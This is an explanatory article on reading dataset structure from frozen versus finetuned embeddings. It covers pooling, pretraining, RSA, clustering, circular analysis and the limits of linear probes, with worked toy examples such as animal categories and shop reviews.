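# Frozen and Finetuned Embeddings in the Study of Dataset Structure

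## What does it mean to read a dataset's structure from embeddings?

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a neural network produces for one item such as a sentence, a photograph or an X-ray. Networks trained on large collections tend to give similar items nearby vectors, and researchers use this to study how a dataset is organised. They pass every item through a network, treat the vectors as points in a space, and examine which points lie close together. The arrangement can reveal subgroups that nobody labelled, or categories that overlap. But the arrangement also depends on the network's original training and on whether the researcher has trained it further on the dataset's own labels. Many researchers keep the network's weights frozen, meaning they do no further training, so that the labels cannot influence what they measure.

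### From an item to a vector

The network that computes embeddings is called an encoder. A text encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then recomputes each token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it. The numbers that control this computation are called weights, and training adjusts them. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a text encoder whose standard version has 12 layers, 110 million weights and vectors of 768 numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of encoders, the largest of which has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

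Every layer of a model produces vectors, so an analyst has to choose which layer to use. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected embeddings from the last layer before the output in 1,697 pretrained vision models. They reasoned that this layer falls between the early layers, which follow low-level visual features, and the output layer, which reduces the input to the categories of the model's original task.

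A text encoder needs one more step, because it produces a vector per token and the analyst usually wants a vector per text. Mean pooling takes the average of the $n$ token vectors:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Alternatively, BERT adds a special marker called [CLS] to the start of every input, and the marker's final vector can represent the whole text. The Qwen3 encoders use the final vector of a marker at the end of the input.

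Mean pooling discards how a text's token vectors are spread around their average, so two texts with very different spreads can get the same embedding. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have close averages but different spreads. Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for plain BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further on pairs of related texts. Most of the encoders trained this way scored lower than their starting models, though all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored higher (0.313, up from 0.242). Long documents raise a separate problem. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that when a text covers several subjects, its embedding is a compromise between them that represents each one less clearly.

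Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without finetuning. If a map of frozen [CLS] vectors looks muddled, the cause may therefore be the pooling rather than the dataset.

### Pretraining, then freezing or finetuning

Before an encoder meets the dataset under study, its makers have pretrained it on a large general collection. For text there are two standard exercises. In next-token prediction the network estimates each token from those before it, and training reduces the loss

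$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Masked prediction hides some tokens (15% in BERT) and trains the network to predict them from the words on both sides. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared masked prediction with next-token prediction on equal architectures and equal data. Masked prediction generally gave better results on text tasks, while next-token models learned more in the early stages of training. The paper scored the models after finetuning, so its results measure usefulness and give little direct evidence about geometry.

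Contrastive learning works on the distances themselves. The network receives an item $q$, a partner $d^{+}$ that belongs with it and several items $d^{-}$ that do not. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^{+})/\tau} + \sum e^{s(q,d^{-})/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is a similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates. Reducing it pulls partners together and pushes the others away. The partners might be a question and its answer, or two croppings of one photograph. CLIP, a widely used image encoder, learned from images paired with their captions. Many other image encoders come from ordinary supervised classification: a network learns to name the objects in ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and the user then drops its output layer.

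A pretrained encoder may already have learned from labels. An ImageNet classifier, for example, is trained on ImageNet's categories. The Qwen3 encoders were trained on about 150 million text pairs that a larger language model had written for tasks including retrieval and classification, then on a smaller, cleaner set. A frozen encoder has learned nothing from the labels of the dataset being studied, but it may well have learned from similar ones.

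*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compares two ways to use a pretrained model. In feature extraction, the weights stay frozen and the model's vectors become input to another analysis or model. In finetuning, training continues on the new task and changes the weights. Peters and colleagues found that the two performed about equally in most cases. With BERT, both reached 84.6% accuracy on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. Finetuning did better at rating how similar two sentences are, with a correlation with human ratings of 87.1 against 82.9, on a scale to 100. These scores measure how well each method predicts answers, and the method that predicts better may not produce vectors that better show how a dataset is arranged.

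### Measuring the arrangement

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, $\lVert u - v \rVert$. Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and cosine distance is usually $1 - \cos(u,v)$. The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) are one unit apart by the Euclidean measure and at distance zero by the cosine measure. If the analyst first rescales every vector to length 1, the disagreement disappears, because then $\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos(u,v))$ and both measures put neighbours in the same order.

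A raw cosine value means little by itself. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average similarity of about 0.99 between mean-pooled BERT vectors, so a pair at 0.98 may be unusually distant.

To compare whole categories, analysts often reduce each to its class mean, the average embedding of all items with that label. This is convenient, but if a label covers two separate subgroups, its class mean falls between them, where there may be no items. Clustering avoids this problem by grouping nearby points without using labels. The common k-means algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

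The distances among $C$ class means fill a square table with zeros down the diagonal. The table is symmetric, so only the part above the diagonal carries information: $C(C-1)/2$ numbers, or 378 for 28 categories. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such tables. It comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it as a way round a matching problem. Nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recorded brain signal, but both systems yield a table of distances among the same stimuli. For the same reason RSA can compare an encoder with 768 dimensions to one with 4,096, or an encoder to a panel of experts. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, write it as

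$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \rho\big(\mathrm{upper}(A),\, \mathrm{upper}(B)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation and "upper" lists the entries above the diagonal.

This example uses invented numbers for four animal categories. The embedding distances are between the mean embeddings of each category's photographs, and the expert distances are a zoologist's ratings of how different the animals are.

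| Pair | Embedding distance | Rank | Expert distance | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin–owl | 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| robin–bat | 0.22 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | −1 |
| robin–mouse | 0.45 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| owl–bat | 0.12 | 1 | 0.70 | 3 | −2 |
| owl–mouse | 0.38 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |
| bat–mouse | 0.30 | 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |

The squared differences sum to 10. With six pairs and no ties, Spearman's formula gives

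$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.71$$

The two tables mostly agree. They differ mainly on the bat, which the encoder puts next to the owl (both fly, often against a dark sky) and the zoologist puts next to the mouse.

To test whether the 0.71 correlation could be due to chance, the usual method is to shuffle the category names in one table and recompute the correlation. Four names have 24 orderings, and in this example only the true one reaches 0.71, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. This test can't give a lower p-value with only four categories, which is a good reason to use more.

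Using ranks means the two scales need not match. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations for this reason. When a reference predicts many equal distances, as one that records only whether two classes share a group does, Spearman's correlation scores it too favorably, and the paper recommends a variant of Kendall's rank correlation instead. However, if all the class means are almost equally far apart, RSA still ranks the distances, and the order may be mostly noise.

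### What analysts look for

A classic use of embeddings is to look for subgroups within a label. Medical researchers use the term hidden stratification when one diagnosis covers several visibly different kinds of case. A classifier can fail on one kind while its average performance looks fine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), k-means within single labels found a group of chest X-rays with a high proportion of images showing drains, but the method found no meaningful split in another collection. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups using frozen CLIP embeddings. A diagnostic classifier's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as sex and age had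 not exposed these weaknesses. However, the clustering also used the diagnostic classifier's predictions, so the groups don't reflect CLIP's geometry alone.

Overlap between categories shows up as items that lie nearer to another class mean than to their own. Zhu and colleagues calculate the expected share of such items in an idealised case. If two categories are round clouds with equal spread $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the share is $\Phi(-\Delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 16% when the means are two spreads apart and about 2% when they are four spreads apart. Real categories are rarely round, but the formula shows that tightening the clouds or moving the means apart during training will reduce the visible overlap, whether or not the categories overlap in the world.

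Mislabelled items call for a more local measure. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, compare an item's distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label, $m_{=}$, and to its nearest neighbour with a different one, $m_{\neq}$:

$$s = \frac{m_{\neq}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\neq}^2}$$

An item at distance 0.3 from its own class and 0.1 from another scores 0.1, which puts it near the top of the list of suspected label errors. A correctly labelled item can score just as low where classes truly overlap, so a person still has to check it. To find duplicates, Gröger and colleagues sort all pairs by distance and inspect the closest.

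The same tools can compare whole datasets. When Pandolfo and colleagues plotted seven image collections in one encoder's space, each collection formed its own cluster, but flower pictures from two of them fell in the same region. The embeddings therefore reflected both the subject of a picture and the collection it came from. If an analyst pools data from two hospitals and finds two clusters, the clusters may reflect only which hospital the data came from.

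### Three sources of the geometry

All of these readings rest on one equation:

**embedding = f(input; weights)**

For a frozen encoder the weights are the pretrained ones, $\theta_0$, and item $x_i$ gets the embedding $f(x_i; \theta_0)$. Finetuning adds a simple classifier with parameters $W$ and $b$ on top and adjusts everything together to predict the labels $y_i$:

$$\min_{\theta, W, b} \; -\sum_{i} \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W f(x_i; \theta) + b\big)_{y_i}$$

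The analyst then discards $W$ and $b$ and keeps the new weights $\theta^{*}$. But $\theta^{*}$ is itself a function of the starting weights, the training items and their labels, so the finetuned embedding is

$$f\big(x_i;\; \theta^{*}(\theta_0, X, Y)\big)$$

with the labels $Y$ inside it. Suppose two people label the same photographs, one by animal and one by background. Frozen embeddings are identical in both cases. Finetuned embeddings will generally differ, although no photograph has changed. Testing on held-out items removes an item's own label from the formula and leaves everyone else's in.

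Each of the three ingredients can strongly affect the result, and sometimes the inputs account for most of it. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings) was used to recover one property of geometric constraints. The probe scored 0.718 to 0.739 on embeddings from pretrained language models and 0.676 to 0.690 on embeddings from models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

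Pretraining can also determine the result. Gröger and colleagues added X-rays to a collection of everyday photographs and ranked all the images by how out of place they looked. With an encoder trained on ImageNet, a random X-ray ranked as more out of place than a random photograph only 11% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. With an encoder trained without labels on the mixed collection itself, the figure was 98%. Yet when Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the new groups of chest X-rays matched the recorded attributes about as closely as the old ones had, and revealed similar gaps in accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that, across vision and text models, how one model's space relates to another's depends on the dataset, the architecture and the task.

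Zhu and colleagues embedded posts from 17 mental-health forums and compared the forums' mean embeddings with a table of shared symptoms. The RSA score was 0.54 with the smaller frozen encoder and 0.71 after finetuning with 28 forum names as labels. The source of posts and the starting weights were the same in both cases, so the labels account for the change. We cannot tell from the score whether the labels uncovered an arrangement already present in the posts or helped to create one.

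An analyst who wants to learn about the inputs therefore has to account for the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and for any training on the labels $Y$. Freezing the encoder removes the dependence on $Y$ but not on $\theta_0$. Repeating the analysis with differently pretrained encoders helps with the latter, because a cluster that appears in all of them is harder to attribute to any one encoder. However, encoders pretrained on similar data can miss the same distinctions.

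## Why leave the encoder frozen?

Suppose a shop has four classes of customer reviews: sports praise, sports complaint, cooking praise and cooking complaint. A frozen encoder puts the four class means at the corners of a rectangle, 4 units apart by topic and 1 unit apart by tone. The diagonals are $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.1$ units long.

An analyst could finetune this encoder to predict tone, or to predict topic. In an idealised case, finetuning removes every difference that does not help to predict the label and puts the two labels 4 units apart. The distances then become:

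| Pair | Frozen | Finetuned on tone | Finetuned on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| sports praise – sports complaint | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| cooking praise – cooking complaint | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| sports praise – cooking praise | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| sports complaint – cooking complaint | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| sports praise – cooking complaint | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| sports complaint – cooking praise | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the tone column would conclude that customers praise a tennis racket and a saucepan in the same terms, while someone who saw only the topic column would conclude that happy and unhappy customers write alike. The second mistake is harder to catch because the topic and frozen columns both show the reviews divided by topic. But finetuning on topic would have produced that division even if the frozen distances had been 1 by topic and 4 by tone.

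Much milder finetuning can also mislead. If it shrinks the topic distance from 4 to 1 and stretches the tone distance from 1 to 3, every group gets a new nearest neighbour.

Tone accounts for about 6% of the variance among the four corners of the invented rectangle, and its share is also small in real encoders. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured this share for sentences from film reviews and found 2.4% to 6.7% in four frozen text encoders. Moghadasi then trained a small network on top of the frozen embeddings to pull sentences of the same tone together, and the share rose to between 85.5% and 96.7%. In three encoders, however, the correlation with human ratings of general sentence similarity fell from 82–88 to 42–47, on a scale to 100. The encoders' own weights never changed, so the experiment does not test full finetuning, but it shows how much training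 on labels can change the proportions of a space.

### Circularity

The main argument for freezing is that labels should not help to produce the evidence about themselves. Let $S(E, Y)$ be any score for how well embeddings $E$ group by labels $Y$. The two analyses compute

$$S\big(f(X; \theta_0),\, Y\big) \quad \text{and} \quad S\big(f(X; \theta^{*}(\theta_0, X, Y)),\, Y\big)$$

In the finetuned version, on the right, $Y$ appears twice. A high score there may mean only that the training worked.

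Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. It means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated it with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They picked the brain locations whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier could tell which kind of object a person was seeing, and which judgment the person was making, with over 90% accuracy. The classifier did equally well on random numbers, because the choice of locations had used both halves. When they chose the locations from independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgment, and to about 75% for the kind of object.

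Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all of these papers' main claims were wrong. They also treated weighting as a continuous form of selection. Finetuning fits that description because it gives more weight to whatever predicts the label.

The same thing happens in a much simpler method. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which chemists and biologists use to map their samples, finds the directions that vary most closely with the labels. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) applied it to random points with random labels. As they raised the number of features from half to 200 times the number of samples, the two meaningless groups separated on the map, but the error on held-out samples stayed between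 48% and 53%, no better than guessing. In other tests, when the classes were real clusters, PLS-DA identified the relevant features better than a method that ignored the labels. *Can We Trust Score Plots?* (Bevilacqua and Bro, 2020) recommends cross-validated maps, which place each sample using a model fitted without it.

Held-out data would reveal whether a finetuned encoder had merely memorised random labels, but it would not correct the table of reviews. Tone is a real property of those reviews, so an encoder finetuned on tone will also group held-out reviews by tone and give the same misleading distances. A held-out test can show that a label corresponds to a real difference between items, but not how large that difference was relative to others before finetuning enlarged it.

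Supervised models can score well at identifying which dataset an image came from even when clustering frozen embeddings fails to separate the datasets. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), supervised models named the right web-scale collection for 84–87% of photographs, but k-means did little better than chance on frozen embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The same clustering method reached 84% accuracy on a collection of pet photographs, so it can find groups when they are prominent. The paper concludes that the separation between collections largely vanishes without labels. This is too strong if the supervised accuracy holds for new photographs, because the collections must then differ in some way. The clustering result means that this difference is too slight for k-means to recover from the frozen embeddings.

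Circularity is less of a problem for relations that the labels do not specify. A list of emotion names, for example, does not show which emotions are similar. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) trained encoders on such labels and compared the results with a psychological model that places similar emotions side by side in a circle. In the text encoder mE5, training raised the agreement between clusters and labels from 0.342 to 0.760, as intended, but lowered the correlation with the circle from 0.574 to 0.317. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation with the circle rose from 0.217 to 0.358. Because the circle is not derived from the training labels, it can provide evidence for or against finetuning that clustering by those labels can't.

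### One measure for several labelings

In the frozen column of the review table, the analyst can compare the 4 for topic with the 1 for tone because both are distances in the same space. The 4s in the finetuned columns come from two different encoders and reflect how strongly each training run separated its labels, so comparing them would not show whether topic or tone matters more in the reviews.

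With a fixed encoder, an analyst can compare all of a dataset's labelings. Moghadasi used nine, and for each calculated the gap between the average cosine similarity of items with the same label and that of items with different labels. In one encoder, Harrier-0.6B, same-label items were more similar by 0.043 for news topics, 0.015 for six emotions and 0.002 for irony. The comparison is rough because some of these tests used different texts. Moghadasi also warns against comparing gaps between encoders, because some encoders give high cosine similarities to almost every pair of items.

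Materials scientists do something similar with models that predict the forces between atoms. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) tests whether materials with nearby frozen embeddings share properties that the models were never trained to predict. As a control, it repeats its probes on models with random weights.

A frozen encoder can also provide a common measure for comparing whole datasets. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares large image collections in the embedding space of a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which avoids computationally intensive processing of each image. However, a common measure can still be inaccurate. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) first used embedding models to measure similarity between text datasets, but the results for computer code were implausible, so it compared token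 frequencies instead.

This argument only requires using the same encoder throughout, and that encoder could be finetuned. An analyst might finetune an encoder on one dataset and then use it to compare ten others. The comparison would be consistent, but it would favour the distinctions drawn by the first dataset's labels. The reason to prefer an encoder without such training is therefore, again, to avoid circularity.

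### Training items and new items

Suppose someone mislabels a sarcastic review complaining about cooking as praise. An encoder finetuned on that review may embed it near real praise, where the error is hard to notice. If the encoder is finetuned only on other reviews, it may embed this one near other complaints. A frozen encoder gives the review the same embedding in both cases.

A frozen encoder applies the same function to every item, so two samples from the same source will have the same distribution of embeddings, apart from chance. If the distributions clearly differ, the sources must differ too. This inference fails if the encoder was finetuned on one of the samples, because finetuning can itself make the embeddings of the training items differ from those of new items.

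Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, applied this reasoning to Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. Its 1.6 million training tweets were labelled automatically as positive or negative based on their emoticons. People labelled the 359 test tweets, which cover a range of chosen subjects. Vargas and colleagues embedded both sets with six pretrained language models and plotted the embeddings along their two directions of greatest variance. The two sets visibly separated in five of the six models. The training and test tweets came from different populations, a problem known as distribution shift.

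They then compared two ways of using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to predict sentiment. One was to finetune all its weights on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets. The other was to keep it frozen and train a linear probe on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets, leaving 59 for testing. The probe reached 86.3% accuracy and the finetuned model 84.1%. An appendix gives the two missing combinations:

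| Training data | Linear probe on frozen GPT-2 | Finetuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 emoticon tweets | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| 300 hand-labelled tweets | 86.3% | 83.7% |

The main comparison changed both the method and the training data. Finetuning was better by 5.4 points with the emoticon tweets, but the frozen model was better by 2.6 points with the hand-labelled tweets. The frozen model's success therefore depended on training data from the same population as the test set. The test set is also small, with only 59 tweets, so each tweet is worth 1.7 points, though the figures are averages over many runs. Vargas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between 86.3% and 84.1%. But their test checks for any difference between two distributions, including in spread, so it does not by itself establish that the probe was more accurate on average.

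Vargas and colleagues argue that finetuning under distribution shift makes it hard to separate what a model could already do from what it learned from mismatched data. To examine this, they finetuned GPT-2 on the emoticon tweets and then trained a new probe on the 300 hand-labelled tweets. Accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 86.3% without finetuning. The gap is little more than one standard error, so it is good evidence that the emoticon tweets didn't help but only weak evidence that they did harm.

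Vargas and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell which of the two sets a tweet came from. Accuracy was 91.4% with pretrained GPT-2, 86.9% with random weights and 92.3% after finetuning. Most of the difference between the sets was therefore detectable without pretraining, and it remained detectable after finetuning. This limits what can be concluded from the plots, which Vargas and colleagues describe as an ad hoc, qualitative way to detect a shift.

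Freezing guarantees equal treatment only for data that the encoder was not pretrained on. If the pretraining data included the training tweets but not the test tweets, the encoder may already treat the two sets differently before the analysis begins.

### Variation between runs

Finetuning involves random choices, such as the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training items, so two analysts who follow the same procedure can end up with different maps. A frozen encoder gives both analysts the same embeddings.

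*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) tried finetuning a sentence encoder on 4,096 school mathematics problems, but kept the pretrained encoder partly because the loss on evaluation data was unstable and stayed well above the training loss. The training ran for 20 passes over this small dataset, and gentler training might have gone better.

Run-to-run variation is the weakest argument for freezing, because an analyst can finetune several times and report the spread. The spread may be small. When Moghadasi retrained the small tone networks with five random seeds each, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1 point on the main dataset. Later steps can also vary when the encoder is frozen, because k-means depends on its starting centres and a probe's accuracy depends on which items it was trained on.

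Freezing the encoder helps locate the source of variation in results. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied how far an embedding has to move before a classifier changes its prediction. They kept the encoders frozen and retrained only the linear classifier on top. The results changed substantially while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Since the embeddings were the same each time, the change must have come from the classifier.

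### Reasons from current practice

Researchers who evaluate encoders have a related reason for freezing them. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) points out that after full finetuning, it is hard to judge whether a good result comes from the finetuning or from the pretrained representation. The paper compares a standard BERT design with a new one, CrossBERT, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. After finetuning, BERT averaged 86.4 and CrossBERT 86.6. With linear probes on frozen embeddings, BERT averaged 67.4 and CrossBERT 73.8, a difference of more than 6 points that the finetuned scores don't show. The same reasoning applies to studying datasets, because an analyst who finetunes the encoder can't credit the original embeddings with anything that finetuning could have supplied.

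Sometimes the analyst has to leave the encoder frozen. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Deep Embeddings for Tree Species Classification* (Ishikawa, Bonannella and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite embeddings from AlphaEarth Foundations to identify tree species in Dutch forests. The makers of AlphaEarth Foundations publish an embedding for each patch of land but have not released the full model, so users cannot finetune it.

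DataEval's *Embeddings*, a documentation page for a tool that checks image datasets, gives the opposite advice. It recommends taking embeddings from a model already trained for the user's task, if there is one, because that model has learned the patterns that matter for the task. This is sensible for someone who wants to know whether a dataset will serve that task, but riskier for someone who wants to discover what else the dataset contains. For broad visual similarity, the same page suggests encoders trained without labels, because they lack "class bias".

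### What freezing removes and what it leaves

Pretraining still shapes a frozen encoder's embeddings, so they are not neutral. But the case for freezing depends only on the embeddings being independent of the labels of the dataset under study.

Frozen embeddings don't depend on the tone labels, so it is easy to check whether reviews group by tone more than they would by chance. An analyst can shuffle the labels a thousand times and recompute the score in seconds. With finetuned embeddings, the analyst would have to finetune again after every shuffle, because the real labels could influence the embeddings during finetuning, and the comparison is fair only if the shuffled labels can too.

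The analyst still has to allow for pretraining. An encoder pretrained mostly on subject matter might give the 4-by-1 rectangle, while one pretrained on star ratings might put the same reviews 1 unit apart by topic and 4 by tone. Both would be frozen, and neither would have been trained on the shop's labels. The analyst can say that topic outweighs tone in a particular encoder, but needs other evidence to say the same of the reviews. *CLUBench* (2026), a comparison of clustering methods, also warns that clustering on pretrained embeddings may benefit from class information the encoder learned during supervised pretraining.

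Clustering frozen embeddings can also miss structure that the embeddings encode. In Moghadasi's study, linear probes recovered the tone of a sentence with up to 91.3% accuracy, but sentences of the same tone were on average only 0.003 to 0.064 closer in cosine similarity than sentences of opposite tone. An analyst who looked only at the clusters could easily conclude that the texts did not differ in tone.

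Finally, the labels can still influence a frozen embedding space through the analyst's choices. Someone who tries ten frozen encoders, several layers and two distance measures, then keeps the combination that best separates praise from complaint, has used the labels to select the space. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned about this kind of selection. To avoid it, the analyst can fix these choices before looking at the labels, or make them on one part of the dataset and measure the structure on another.

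## How are frozen embeddings probed, and what can a probe show?

A frozen encoder gives the analyst a fixed table of vectors. To find out whether, for example, praise and complaints differ in that table, the analyst needs a probe, and most probes use labels. Unlike in finetuning, these labels cannot change the geometry, because they are used only after the embeddings have been computed. But a probe can still score well for reasons that have little to do with how the data are arranged.

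### Five methods and where they use labels

A linear probe gives each class $c$ a list of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and predicts the class with the highest score $w_c \cdot x + b_c$. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels of the training items. The analyst then compares the predictions for held-out items with the items' labels.

The nearest-class-mean method computes the class means from the training items and assigns a new item to the closest one. The squared distance to a class mean $\mu_c$ is

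$$\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot x + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest-class-mean method is a linear probe with its weights fixed at $w_c = \mu_c$ and its offsets at $b_c = -\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2/2$. A trained linear probe can give a large weight to a direction in which the classes differ only slightly, whereas the nearest-class-mean method uses the distances as they are.

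Nearest-neighbour classification finds the few labelled items closest to a new one and gives it the most common label among them. It works even if a class occupies several separate regions.

K-means clustering groups items without using their labels. The analyst then uses the labels to measure how well the groups match them. One common score, the adjusted Rand index, counts the pairs of items that are together in both groupings or apart in both, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the analyst sets the number of clusters to the number of distinct labels, the clustering does use a little label information.

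Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, proposed a method that examines the regions occupied by each label without training a classifier to predict them. It relies on convex hulls. The convex hull of some points in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Treat every training item as its own cluster.
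2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest.
3. Merge them if the hull of the merged cluster would not overlap a cluster with a different label. Otherwise, rule that merger out.
4. Repeat until no permitted merger remains.

To check whether clusters $C$ and $C'$ overlap, the program looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$w \cdot x + b \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } x \in C, \qquad w \cdot x + b \le -1 \;\text{ for every } x \in C'$$

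If the convex hulls of two clusters don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate the clusters. Many boundaries may do so, and the maximum-margin separator is the one whose distance to the nearest point is largest. Twice that distance is the gap between the two hulls, which DirectProbe reports as the distance between the clusters.

The shop's customer reviews show how the methods can disagree. Suppose that each of the four groups forms a small, tight cloud at its corner of the frozen rectangle, 4 units apart by topic and 1 by tone. Suppose also that one employee answers sports praise and cooking complaints, while a colleague answers the rest. The analyst probes for tone and for the employee:

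| Method | Use of labels | Tone | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Training and scoring | 100% | 75% at best |
| Nearest class mean | Averaging and scoring | 100% | About 50% |
| Nearest neighbours | Voting and scoring | 100% | 100% |
| k-means, two clusters | Scoring | 50% | 50% |
| DirectProbe | Building the clusters | 2 clusters | 3 clusters |

K-means splits the reviews by topic because that is the larger difference, so its groups match neither label. Each employee's reviews occupy opposite corners of the rectangle, so the two class means coincide at the centre and no straight line separates the labels. DirectProbe can merge one employee's two corners, but merging the colleague's corners as well would make the two hulls cross.

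In Zhou and Srikumar's experiments with five text encoders, DirectProbe usually found one cluster per label. The exception was RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT. With 17 part-of-speech labels, DirectProbe divided its word embeddings into 1,487 clusters. Yet a linear classifier correctly labelled 99.97% of the 16,860 training words, all but about five. Because a few hard-to-separate words can add so many clusters, the number of clusters is a poor measure of how much the classes overlap.

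The distances between labels were more informative. On a test of preposition meanings, Zhou and Srikumar split the range of distances into three equal parts. The part with the smallest distances contained 54% of the label pairs but 97% of the best classifier's errors. They also applied the method to finetuned encoders.

### Random labels in 768 dimensions

Three points in a plane can be given two labels in eight ways, and if the points are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the labels every time. With four points, a straight line cannot separate some labelings, as in the example of the two employees. In general, a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can separate any labeling of up to $d + 1$ points, provided that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on.

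Suppose an analyst embeds 100 items in 768 dimensions and tosses a coin to label each one $+1$ or $-1$. Let $X$ be the table of embeddings, with one row per item, and $y$ the list of labels. A linear probe with no offset fits the labels exactly if

$$Xw = y$$

This is a system of 100 equations with 768 unknowns. If no embedding is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

$$w = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

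because multiplying it by $X$ gives back $y$. The formula works for any $y$, so the probe can fit all $2^{100}$ possible labelings, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of them. Its 100% training accuracy is a result of the dimensions and contains no information about the items.

The guarantee ends at 769 items, but Thomas Cover's counting theorem shows that half of all labelings are still separable at 1,538 items, after which the share falls quickly.

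The same arithmetic applies to DirectProbe. With the 100 random labels, it would return two clusters, its best possible result, and the gap between them would be greater than zero. If the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each label has 50 items, the gap is $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$.

This affects how informative the published cluster counts are. The test of preposition meanings had 4,282 training items and 46 labels, so two average-sized labels together had about 186 items. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate that many items however they were labeled. For relations between pairs of nouns, Zhou and Srikumar joined two BERT embeddings into one of 1,536 dimensions, and two average-sized labels had 1,600 items. Random labels would almost always be separable there too. The result for parts of speech is more informative, because two average-sized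 labels had nearly 2,000 items in 768 dimensions. Rerunning DirectProbe with shuffled labels would show how much of each distance comes from the number of dimensions alone.

### Held-out items

The simplest remedy is to score the probe on items it was not trained on. If the analyst trains on 80 of the coin-toss items and tests on the other 20, training accuracy is 100% and expected test accuracy is 50%. However, with 20 test items, a probe with no real ability scores 65% or more about 13% of the time, so small tests need repeated splits or a comparison with shuffled labels.

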